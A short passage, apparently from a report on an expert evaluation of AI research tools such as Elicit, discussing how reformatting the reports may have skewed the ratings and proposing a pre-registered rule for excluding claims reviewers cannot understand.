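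The reports' formatting may have contributed to the mistake, along with Elicit or the judge. Hwang and colleagues converted all the reports to one format to hide their origin, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports less appealing to the experts. If the conversion also made Elicit's claims harder to follow, the remedy would be to fix the packet and have new reviewers rate the claims again.

Any exclusion rule should apply to individual claims from every system, and the auditors should write it before they see any agreement figures. For example, they could exclude a claim from the support ratings if two reviewers independently mark it "not understandable" before they see the source. They would then report each system's share of such claims beside its support rate.
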